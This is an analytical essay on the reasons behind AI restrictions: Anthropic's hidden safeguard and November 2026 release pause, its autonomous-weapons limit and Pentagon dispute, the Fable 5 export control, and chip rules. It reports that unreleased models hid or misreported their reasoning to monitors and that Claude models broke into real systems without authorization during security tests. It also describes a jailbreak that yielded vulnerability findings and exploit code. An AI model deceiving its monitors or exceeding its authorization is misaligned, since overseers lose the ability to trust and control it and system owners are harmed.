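Anthropic could reply that acceleration by companies that ignore the rules is more dangerous than acceleration by one that takes precautions, as its remark about the actors "most willing to violate these terms" roughly suggests. But that argument requires outsiders to trust Anthropic's precautions, and the secrecy made this harder. Because of the secrecy, researchers also could not tell when the restriction applied to them, so they could not collect examples to show that it was too broad or no longer necessary.

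Anthropic stopped hiding the safeguard within 48 hours, changing it so that users would see when it had triggered. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," a spokesperson said. Anthropic's *System Card* for the two models, revised on June 11, describes the new version, in which an Opus model answers the request, as it does for the other restricted topics. Anthropic also amended the card's discussion of the model's welfare to clarify that the concerns described there were about the hidden version.

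Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped enforcing it invisibly, because the backlash had made that too embarrassing. Neither of its reasons for the restriction had lapsed, since models could still speed up AI research and the terms of service still banned competing models. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

As with o1, outsiders cannot tell which of the disclosed reasons motivated the restriction. Anthropic has not said whether it would let customers use Claude to build a rival if AI models stopped being useful for accelerating AI research. In November, it began applying something like the safety reason to itself when it said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next. This partly answers Howard, though a short wait for Anthropic is much milder than an open-ended limit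 on everyone else.

### The November 2026 release pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing down AI development. In it, he disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which did not yet meet the standard that more capable models required. Anthropic had called its classifiers robust enough in June, but that judgment was about Fable 5, a less capable model.

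Some press coverage confused the pause with two other restrictions in the same essay. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) gives the reasons for the delay in training. Amodei said the delay was proactive rather than a response to any incident.

| Restriction | Anthropic's stated reason | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers are below the required standard | Better classifiers |
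| Limited use of one frontier model by staff | Testing was unfinished, and monitoring and controls needed strengthening | More testing and stronger controls |
| Training of the next model put off by at least six weeks | Security against theft of the model, and alignment | Enough progress by January; otherwise a longer delay |

A week earlier, Mills (2026) had described a more basic worry in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources told her that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem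 could be fixed, and others thought the companies should stop training new models.

The employees were worried about what the model might do when nobody had asked it for anything harmful. Better misuse classifiers would not settle that worry, because they address requests for help with something harmful, such as breaking into a company's network.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems or took other unauthorized actions during security tests, with no malicious user to detect. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

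Misuse and loss of control overlap somewhat, however. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for those evaluations. A classifier that detects network attacks may well block one whether a criminal requested it or the model initiated it, so better classifiers could reduce both risks from a released model. They would help less with harms they weren't built to detect, and not at all if someone stole the model and ran it without them.

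In October, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) described a method in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations immediately after responding. On Fable 5, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Since June, it had also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This does not prove that Fable 5's launch safeguards had failed, because they covered only certain topics, but it makes the company's dissatisfaction in November easier to understand. The method should improve as models do, but it relies on the model to report honestly, so it would be unreliable with a model that misleads its monitors.

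Some of the people Mills describes want to solve the problem by keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson said this is not enough: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, supports this. For most forms of misalignment it considers, Anthropic rated a catastrophe from customers' use as unlikely compared with one from its own internal use. Staff may give a model access to the company's code and research systems, which customers do not have. Pausing a release does not reduce that danger, which is presumably why Anthropic also limited internal use of one model.

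Loss of control is a stated concern alongside misuse. Amodei listed both risks in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that preventing misuse depends on safeguards and testing, while preventing loss of control depends on careful training, the ability to inspect a model and a willingness to hold it back. Anthropic has not said whether the risk of losing control would be enough on its own to justify withholding a model from the public. The stated reason for the release pause is that the classifiers are not yet good enough, and if that is the only reason, the pause should end when they are.

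The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of care will be enough for long. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, other than the economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for the superintelligent systems the company is trying to build. One of the researchers Mills interviewed similarly said that models smarter than their developers will be able to trick them, and that many existing precautions will then stop working. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

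The stated reason for withholding the models still holds because the classifiers do not yet meet the standard. If they meet it and Anthropic releases the models, employees who fear losing control of the models will have reason to ask what happened to their objection. If Anthropic still withholds the models, it will need to give loss of control as the reason, perhaps for the first time. Critics may then accuse it of changing its criteria, but it will be able to cite warnings it published months earlier.

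## Would Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons survive reliable models?

Nine months before Amodei announced the release pause, he defended another restriction that seemed to depend on a technical problem. Anthropic sold Claude to the US Department of Defense (the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls it). The contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In February 2026 the Department threatened to drop Anthropic unless it gave up both limits, and Amodei publicly refused.

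### Two limits with different reasons

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. If such surveillance was legal, he argued, it was only because the law had not caught up.

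Better models make Amodei's objection stronger, because a model that assembled the records perfectly would threaten privacy more than one that muddled them. If Congress banned the practice, the limit would become unnecessary, since a contract for lawful uses would already exclude it, but his reason for opposing the practice would still hold.

He treated weapons differently from surveillance, writing that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to help the Department improve their reliability, but the Department had not accepted. He made no similar offer to help with surveillance.

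Amodei then added a second reason. He wrote that without proper oversight, these weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails they needed "don't exist today". A reader could take this as the first reason repeated, because poor judgment is a kind of unreliability.

Amodei was clearer the next day, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, where he described two dangers. A weapon might shoot a civilian or a soldier on its own side, and one person or a few people might control "an army of 10 million drones". He said that military accountability assumes human soldiers use common sense, and that with such an army somebody had to settle "who is holding the button and who can say no". He ruled out domestic mass surveillance but said Anthropic was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons.

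### Is the oversight reason enough by itself?

Reliable models would remove the first danger but could make the second worse. Soldiers ordered to fire on a peaceful crowd may refuse, but a drone that reliably follows orders will fire. Amodei made a similar point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay online by June 2026, warning that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained humans would be more likely to object to.

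Amodei has not said whether the lack of oversight would justify the weapons limit by itself, but his wording in February suggests that it would. He wrote that the weapons need proper guardrails and made no exception for accurate ones. If a weapon must be both reliable and properly overseen before Anthropic will support it, then the limit has two reasons behind it, unreliability and lack of oversight, and either is enough by itself.

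Amodei had also raised the concern about oversight before the statement. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that his main fear about autonomous weapons was too few "fingers on the button". He was discussing how governments might seize power, and he said little about malfunctions. If Anthropic one day defends the limit on grounds of oversight alone, critics could not fairly accuse it of substituting a new reason.

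However, in the CBS interview he asked only for "a conversation" about oversight, and said his worry "doesn't mean we shouldn't have" the drone fleet. He also said the United States might need autonomous weapons because its adversaries would have them. If China fielded reliable ones, Anthropic would come under great pressure to drop its limit, and could no longer argue that the technology did not work.

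The oversight reason, the worry that too few people would be in control, also covers fewer weapons than the limit does. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles does not give anyone the power to take over a country, but an unreliable one could still kill the wrong people. Unreliability is therefore a reason to withhold Claude from both the gun and the drone army, while the oversight reason applies mainly to the army. If reliability stopped being a problem, the oversight reason would clearly support a limit on large forces and the systems that coordinate them, but it would be a weaker argument for banning every autonomous weapon.

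Another criticism is that the limit addresses the wrong danger. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* features Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons under President Biden. According to the newsletter's summary, the genuine risks have less to do with killer drones than with generals who trust their dashboards too much. Anthropic's limit would not apply to a commander who approves every strike an AI suggests, because a human is still making the decision. Commanders would probably do this more often if the models were more reliable.

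The reliability reason holds for now. Amodei gave no error rate or test that would satisfy him, although his comparison with soldiers suggests that a model should at least match their judgment. Claude has improved a great deal since February, but Anthropic partly blamed its models' break-ins on a willingness to do harm, which would be a problem in a weapon.

### What would count as oversight?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed requiring autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that direct them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the courts could hold an "off switch". Developers could also train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate authority.

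Outsiders can verify an off switch fairly easily by checking who holds it and whether it works. Training is harder to verify, and it again raises the question of reliability, because the weapon would have to recognize a genuine court order and obey it even when its commander objected.

Amodei also proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, because he saw no justification for using them against Americans. He was recommending a law, not interpreting Anthropic's contract. If the company applied the same view to its own customers, part of the weapons limit would rest on values and would remain even if both of the reasons he gave in February lapsed.

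| Use of Claude | If models become reliable | If outside oversight exists too |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | Still off limits | Still off limits |
| Autonomous weapons against foreign forces | Off limits until the oversight exists | Acceptable in principle |
| Autonomous weapons at home | Off limits until the oversight exists | Off limits if Anthropic follows Amodei's proposal |

The government and Anthropic could agree that autonomous weapons need oversight and still disagree about whether it already exists. The government might say it does. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on a memorandum from June, accountability for military AI runs from the American people through the elected president to the warfighter. Trump also told agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable or modify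 an AI system that troops depend on. But Amodei worries partly about the people at the top of that chain, and in January he suggested involving branches of government other than the executive.

Congress could settle some of this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress in July, but the panel's approval does not make the rules law. According to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a more basic obstacle is that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

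The Pentagon is not waiting for an agreement. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) described as the military's twelfth combatant command. By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

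Anthropic has not published a test for when either reason would no longer count. Amodei's proposals come closest, but he addressed them to legislators and did not promise that Anthropic would drop the limit if they passed.

### Why the Department objected

The Department objected to a supplier setting limits at all. In a January 9 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wanted models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He and Amodei may therefore have disagreed about both who should decide and how reliable a model needs to be.

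The Department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted either use that Anthropic prohibited. The Indiana Lawyer's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways* quotes him as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, and that the Department did not want AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. But he also said that the Department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" on which it made operational decisions, and that Anthropic's limits could jeopardize critical operations.

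There is a reasonable case for this, since voters can remove a government but not the head of Anthropic, and a commander needs to know that a tool will not stop working during a battle because of its maker's policy. An appeals court accepted the second argument in September when it upheld one of the Department's measures against Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

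Amodei told CBS News that a private company can choose what to sell and that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. His interviewer objected that Boeing does not tell the military how to use its aircraft. Amodei answered that generals understand aircraft fairly well, but AI is new and changing so fast that its developers are better placed to judge what it can do reliably. That answer supports the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit, since Anthropic has no special expertise in civil liberties. He conceded that arguments between a company and the Pentagon were not a long-term solution, and that Congress should act.

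If the Department wanted neither use, it is unclear why the two sides could not agree. Amodei said one draft appeared to accept the limits but contained phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". Fortune (2026) suggested the dispute might be about how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". In any case, a more reliable Claude would not have ended the dispute, because the Department would still have objected to a supplier's limit on surveillance.

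### How OpenAI and Google changed their policies

In January 2024 OpenAI removed its usage policy's general ban on "military and warfare" uses, but it still forbade people from using its services to develop weapons or harm others. It told reporters that it wanted simpler, clearer rules, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its explanation was that the old ban covered too much, and it did not say that military AI had become safer or that the original reason for the ban had lapsed.

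Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead.

Google's pledge had no exception for reliable weapons, which made it more like Anthropic's limit on surveillance than its limit on weapons. It still lasted less than seven years. Competition with other countries does not show that Google was wrong to worry about building weapons, but the company evidently came to think that other things mattered more. A restriction based on values can therefore end when a company's priorities change, even though better engineering can't remove the reason for it.

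By 2026 both companies were working closely with the military. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained contracts that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

OpenAI went further in February 2026, when it agreed to deploy its models on classified networks just as Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had held back earlier because its safeguards were not ready. That reason lapsed once OpenAI judged that it had fixed the problem. OpenAI also wanted to give the military strong models and to calm the dispute between the Department and the AI companies.

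OpenAI announced the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions. It did not make its line on autonomous weapons conditional on reliability. But its contract allows the Department to use the models for "all lawful purposes". It bars using them to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. If officials stopped requiring human control, that clause would no longer restrict the Department.

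OpenAI says this cannot happen because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. In the passage OpenAI published, the sentence about testing cites the weapons directive with its date, January 2023, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The difference could matter because Trump's June memorandum ordered a new directive. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics question whether the limits hold under existing laws and policies.

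OpenAI also relies on a technical barrier. It provides its models only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access may keep OpenAI's models out of individual drones, but it is less of an obstacle to the system Amodei described in January, in which a more powerful AI coordinates the whole force and could presumably run in a datacenter.

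OpenAI obtained more explicit wording on surveillance. A few days after the deal, OpenAI and the Department added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, which was Amodei's example. So the Department could accept a supplier's written limit on that practice, at least when the clause began "Consistent with applicable laws".

Anthropic has kept both of its limits and lost Pentagon work as a result. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the Pentagon's technology chief confirmed in September that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from the company. Even if Claude became reliable enough for weapons, the Pentagon would have other suppliers.

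## Why did the US export control on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 end after 18 days?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, the laws that restrict which goods and technology may go to foreigners, to cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It withdrew the order 18 days later.

### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected organizations on June 9. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic.

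According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, but added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. On June 12 the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models could do the same things.

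At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026) was querying Fable 5 with a script about once a minute and stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

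On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What reason did the government give?

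Anthropic, rather than the government, announced the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood from conversations with officials that they were worried about a jailbreak.

Reporters later obtained the letter, in which Lutnick gave a somewhat different reason. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, which export lawyers call *diversion*. He offered no evidence for this, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, notes that he gave no basis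 for why the restrictions were necessary.

The two reasons are compatible, since a jailbreak could give a foreign intelligence service abilities that the safeguards were supposed to block. But neither fits the order very well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) makes a similar point, although it says the public record supports the government's worry about foreign military intelligence. A jailbreak of Fable 5 also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had most of the abilities a jailbreak might unlock.

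Diversion better explains the treatment of Mythos 5, including why it came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards. The government could approve a list of organizations for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 was open to anyone, so its safeguards had to keep foreign spies from using its hacking abilities.

### Was the danger ordinary, or did Anthropic fix it?

Anthropic argued from the first evening that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special about Fable 5, and it later published its tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration.

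If those results are right, Chinese intelligence would have gained very little from the jailbreak, because a Chinese model could already do what Amazon had reported. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter two days after the order.

However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and a determined attacker might have used the same technique to get something worse. Anthropic thought this unlikely. It had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones, and it said the technique had bypassed the classifiers only for requests within that safety margin. Officials may also have had other evidence. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) mentions reports that researchers at several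 companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it interrupted more harmless coding work. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's researchers therefore do not seem to have thought that Fable 5 was badly protected before the change.

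The tests and the new classifier both weakened the case for the order, but they imply different things about whether it had been justified. If weaker models could do the same things, the danger was not specific to Fable 5, so the government had no good reason to single it out, and Anthropic did not need a new classifier to make it as safe as its competitors. If the jailbreak was a serious danger that the classifier removed, the government was right to act on June 12 and to stop once the classifier worked.

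Anthropic could consistently argue both that the danger was ordinary and that it had fixed the fault, because a company may fix a trivial fault to satisfy a regulator. The government could not easily accept both arguments, because agreeing that the danger was ordinary would have meant either admitting that it had taken a widely used product off the market for little reason or restricting many other models.

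The timing suggests that the fix influenced officials more than the comparison did. They had heard about the other models before they issued the order, but still kept the controls for 18 days. Anthropic's more thorough tests may still have helped persuade them later.

The fix, a classifier that stops one technique, was also narrower than what officials had reportedly wanted. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that the government insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. Anthropic and many security experts thought this was impossible for any AI model. The classifier does not meet that standard, so the government must have dropped the standard if it ever held it.

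### The government's account

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest defense of the order in a post on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes him as saying that a partner trusted by both sides had come forward with the jailbreak, that Amodei refused to fix it or take the model down, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Sacks wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

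Sacks also argued that a way past Fable 5's safeguards was serious almost by definition, because Anthropic had itself described the hacking abilities of Mythos as dangerous and had sold Fable 5 to the public on the understanding that its safeguards would contain them. The comparison with other models does not fully refute this argument. An official who had been told for two months how dangerous Mythos was might reasonably act before knowing how far the jailbreak went.

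Sacks was describing what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government, and Anthropic's side disputes parts of it. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign that it saw a threat before it issued the ultimatum. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. But Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for* (2026) recounts that a senior White House official told Politico the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Everyone seems to agree that Anthropic said the jailbreak was not serious, but it is less clear whether that amounted to a refusal to fix it.

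Lutnick described the end of the controls in terms of diversion. He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in his June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. In a June 30 post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that he thought the risk had fallen, and he did not say that it had been small all along.

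He did not publish the evaluation. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three promises from Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in his final letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The promise about future releases does not make Fable 5 harder to jailbreak, which suggests that the government wanted more say over Anthropic's releases in general, as well as a patch for Fable 5.

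In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he attributed it to an assessment of how dangerous it would be for the model to spread. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required.

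### Were there other motives?

Journalists reported two security concerns that the government did not give publicly. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person familiar with the matter, who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. This would explain both the worry about diversion and the inclusion of Mythos 5. But Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how the White House had found out, and Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. The story also changed as other outlets repeated it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that the suspected group had used the jailbreak that Amazon found.

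The other concern was whom Anthropic trusted with Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them foreign, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic confirmed part of this, saying the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic had quickly done so. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

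The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. If so, at least one agency wanted the restriction before anyone had jailbroken the model, and Amazon's report gave it an opportunity to act. This is better evidence of an unstated concern than anything officials said afterwards, because it predates the decision. But the *Post*'s account relies on anonymous sources, and the agency's pressure may not have caused the decision. The pressure also would not make the jailbreak a pretext, since officials who already worried about Mythos had more reason to take a jailbreak seriously.

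Many people suspected retaliation instead. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic a few months earlier, and Sacks had accused the company in October of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He denied any connection between the export controls and the Pentagon dispute. No document or named witness contradicts him, so the case for retaliation rests mostly on the bad relations and the timing.

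There is better evidence that personal relations affected how the dispute ended. While the models were still offline, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei then took a hands-off role in the talks to reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. His co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, who addressed the final letter to Brown. In September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). He would have had less reason to talk about sides if he cared only about diversion.

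The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence against the idea that the export control was meant only to punish Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners whose names it had shared with the government, which had requested the limit before the launch. The government made this request even though OpenAI's chief executive had sat next to Trump at a summit the week before. But Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request, and received it after launching its models.

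In July, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of either for less than about $14,000. An attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. If weak safeguards were enough to justify an export control, those two models would seem to be better candidates than Fable 5. However, a jailbreak matters less if the model is worse at hacking, and FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had improved it.

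### What remained after the controls ended

Anthropic expanded its cooperation with the government, promising designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, give the government computing power for research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he did not define what would count as a change in circumstances or a breach.

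Anthropic also proposed a way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- **breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on;
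- **ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- **discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

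Anthropic therefore built its main argument against the June order into the scale. If its tests of the other models were correct, the jailbreak that shut down Fable 5 would probably have scored zero or close to it. This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but the score depends heavily on who chooses the models for comparison. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI head Gleave and his co-authors, complains that AI companies already dispute the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and decide when to fix them.

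The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks similar to the one security engineers use for ordinary software flaws. Companies and officials could use it to discuss jailbreaks in the same terms, but it does not bind the government.

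The government has been slower to explain its own standard. The Atlantic Council's article recommended that officials publish their criteria, put their findings in writing before suspending a model, and send those findings to Congress within 48 hours. It also recommended that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. In August, five senators asked the administration for its criteria for "imposing, narrowing, or lifting" restrictions on AI models (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also asked how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability or an unacceptable capability. Anthropic and the administration had disagreed about roughly this question in June.

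The next day, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished its framework for testing advanced models. Trump had ordered the framework ten days before the export controls, and under his order a classified benchmark determines which models are covered. Testing before release may catch the next jailbreak earlier. But as of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a standard for when a jailbreak justifies taking a model away from its users, or for what a company must do to restore access.

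## How have the reasons for restricting AI chip sales to China changed?

The June order on Claude reached Anthropic as a letter, and the public learned the reasons for it bit by bit. The government's rules on AI chips are easier to study because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes each one with an explanation. BIS restricted chip sales to China in 2022, relaxed the restriction in January 2026 and tightened a different part of it that November. Its explanations changed over that period.

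### What the law allows export controls to be for

BIS writes these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act allows export controls only as far as they are necessary for foreign policy or for national security, chiefly to limit other countries' military potential. It also lists more specific purposes, such as stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving American military superiority, strengthening the defense industry and protecting human rights. Congress also declared that national security requires the United States to lead in technology, and that this leadership requires American companies to be competitive in world markets.

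Officials can therefore apply the Act either to stop a sale, by citing the buyer's military, or to allow it, by citing the seller's competitiveness. The Act does not list raising revenue or holding back a rival's economy for its own sake among its aims. An official with either goal would have to connect it to security or foreign policy, so the phrase "national security" in a chip rule is weak evidence of which concern mattered most.

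Most agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. The Act exempts BIS from this requirement and from most of the usual court review. BIS often asks for comments once a rule is in force, but it does not have to answer objections beforehand or explain what happened to a reason it gave earlier.

### The reasons BIS gave in 2022

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced that companies would need a license to sell advanced AI chips to China, and that it would refuse most applications, a policy called a *presumption of denial*. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave several grounds for this under the single heading of national security and foreign policy:

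- **Military modernization.** China was using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and in autonomous systems for tasks such as jamming.
- **Weapons of mass destruction.** It was also using these computers to design and test nuclear weapons and missiles.
- **Human rights abuses.** Chinese authorities were using AI surveillance tools to monitor and track citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

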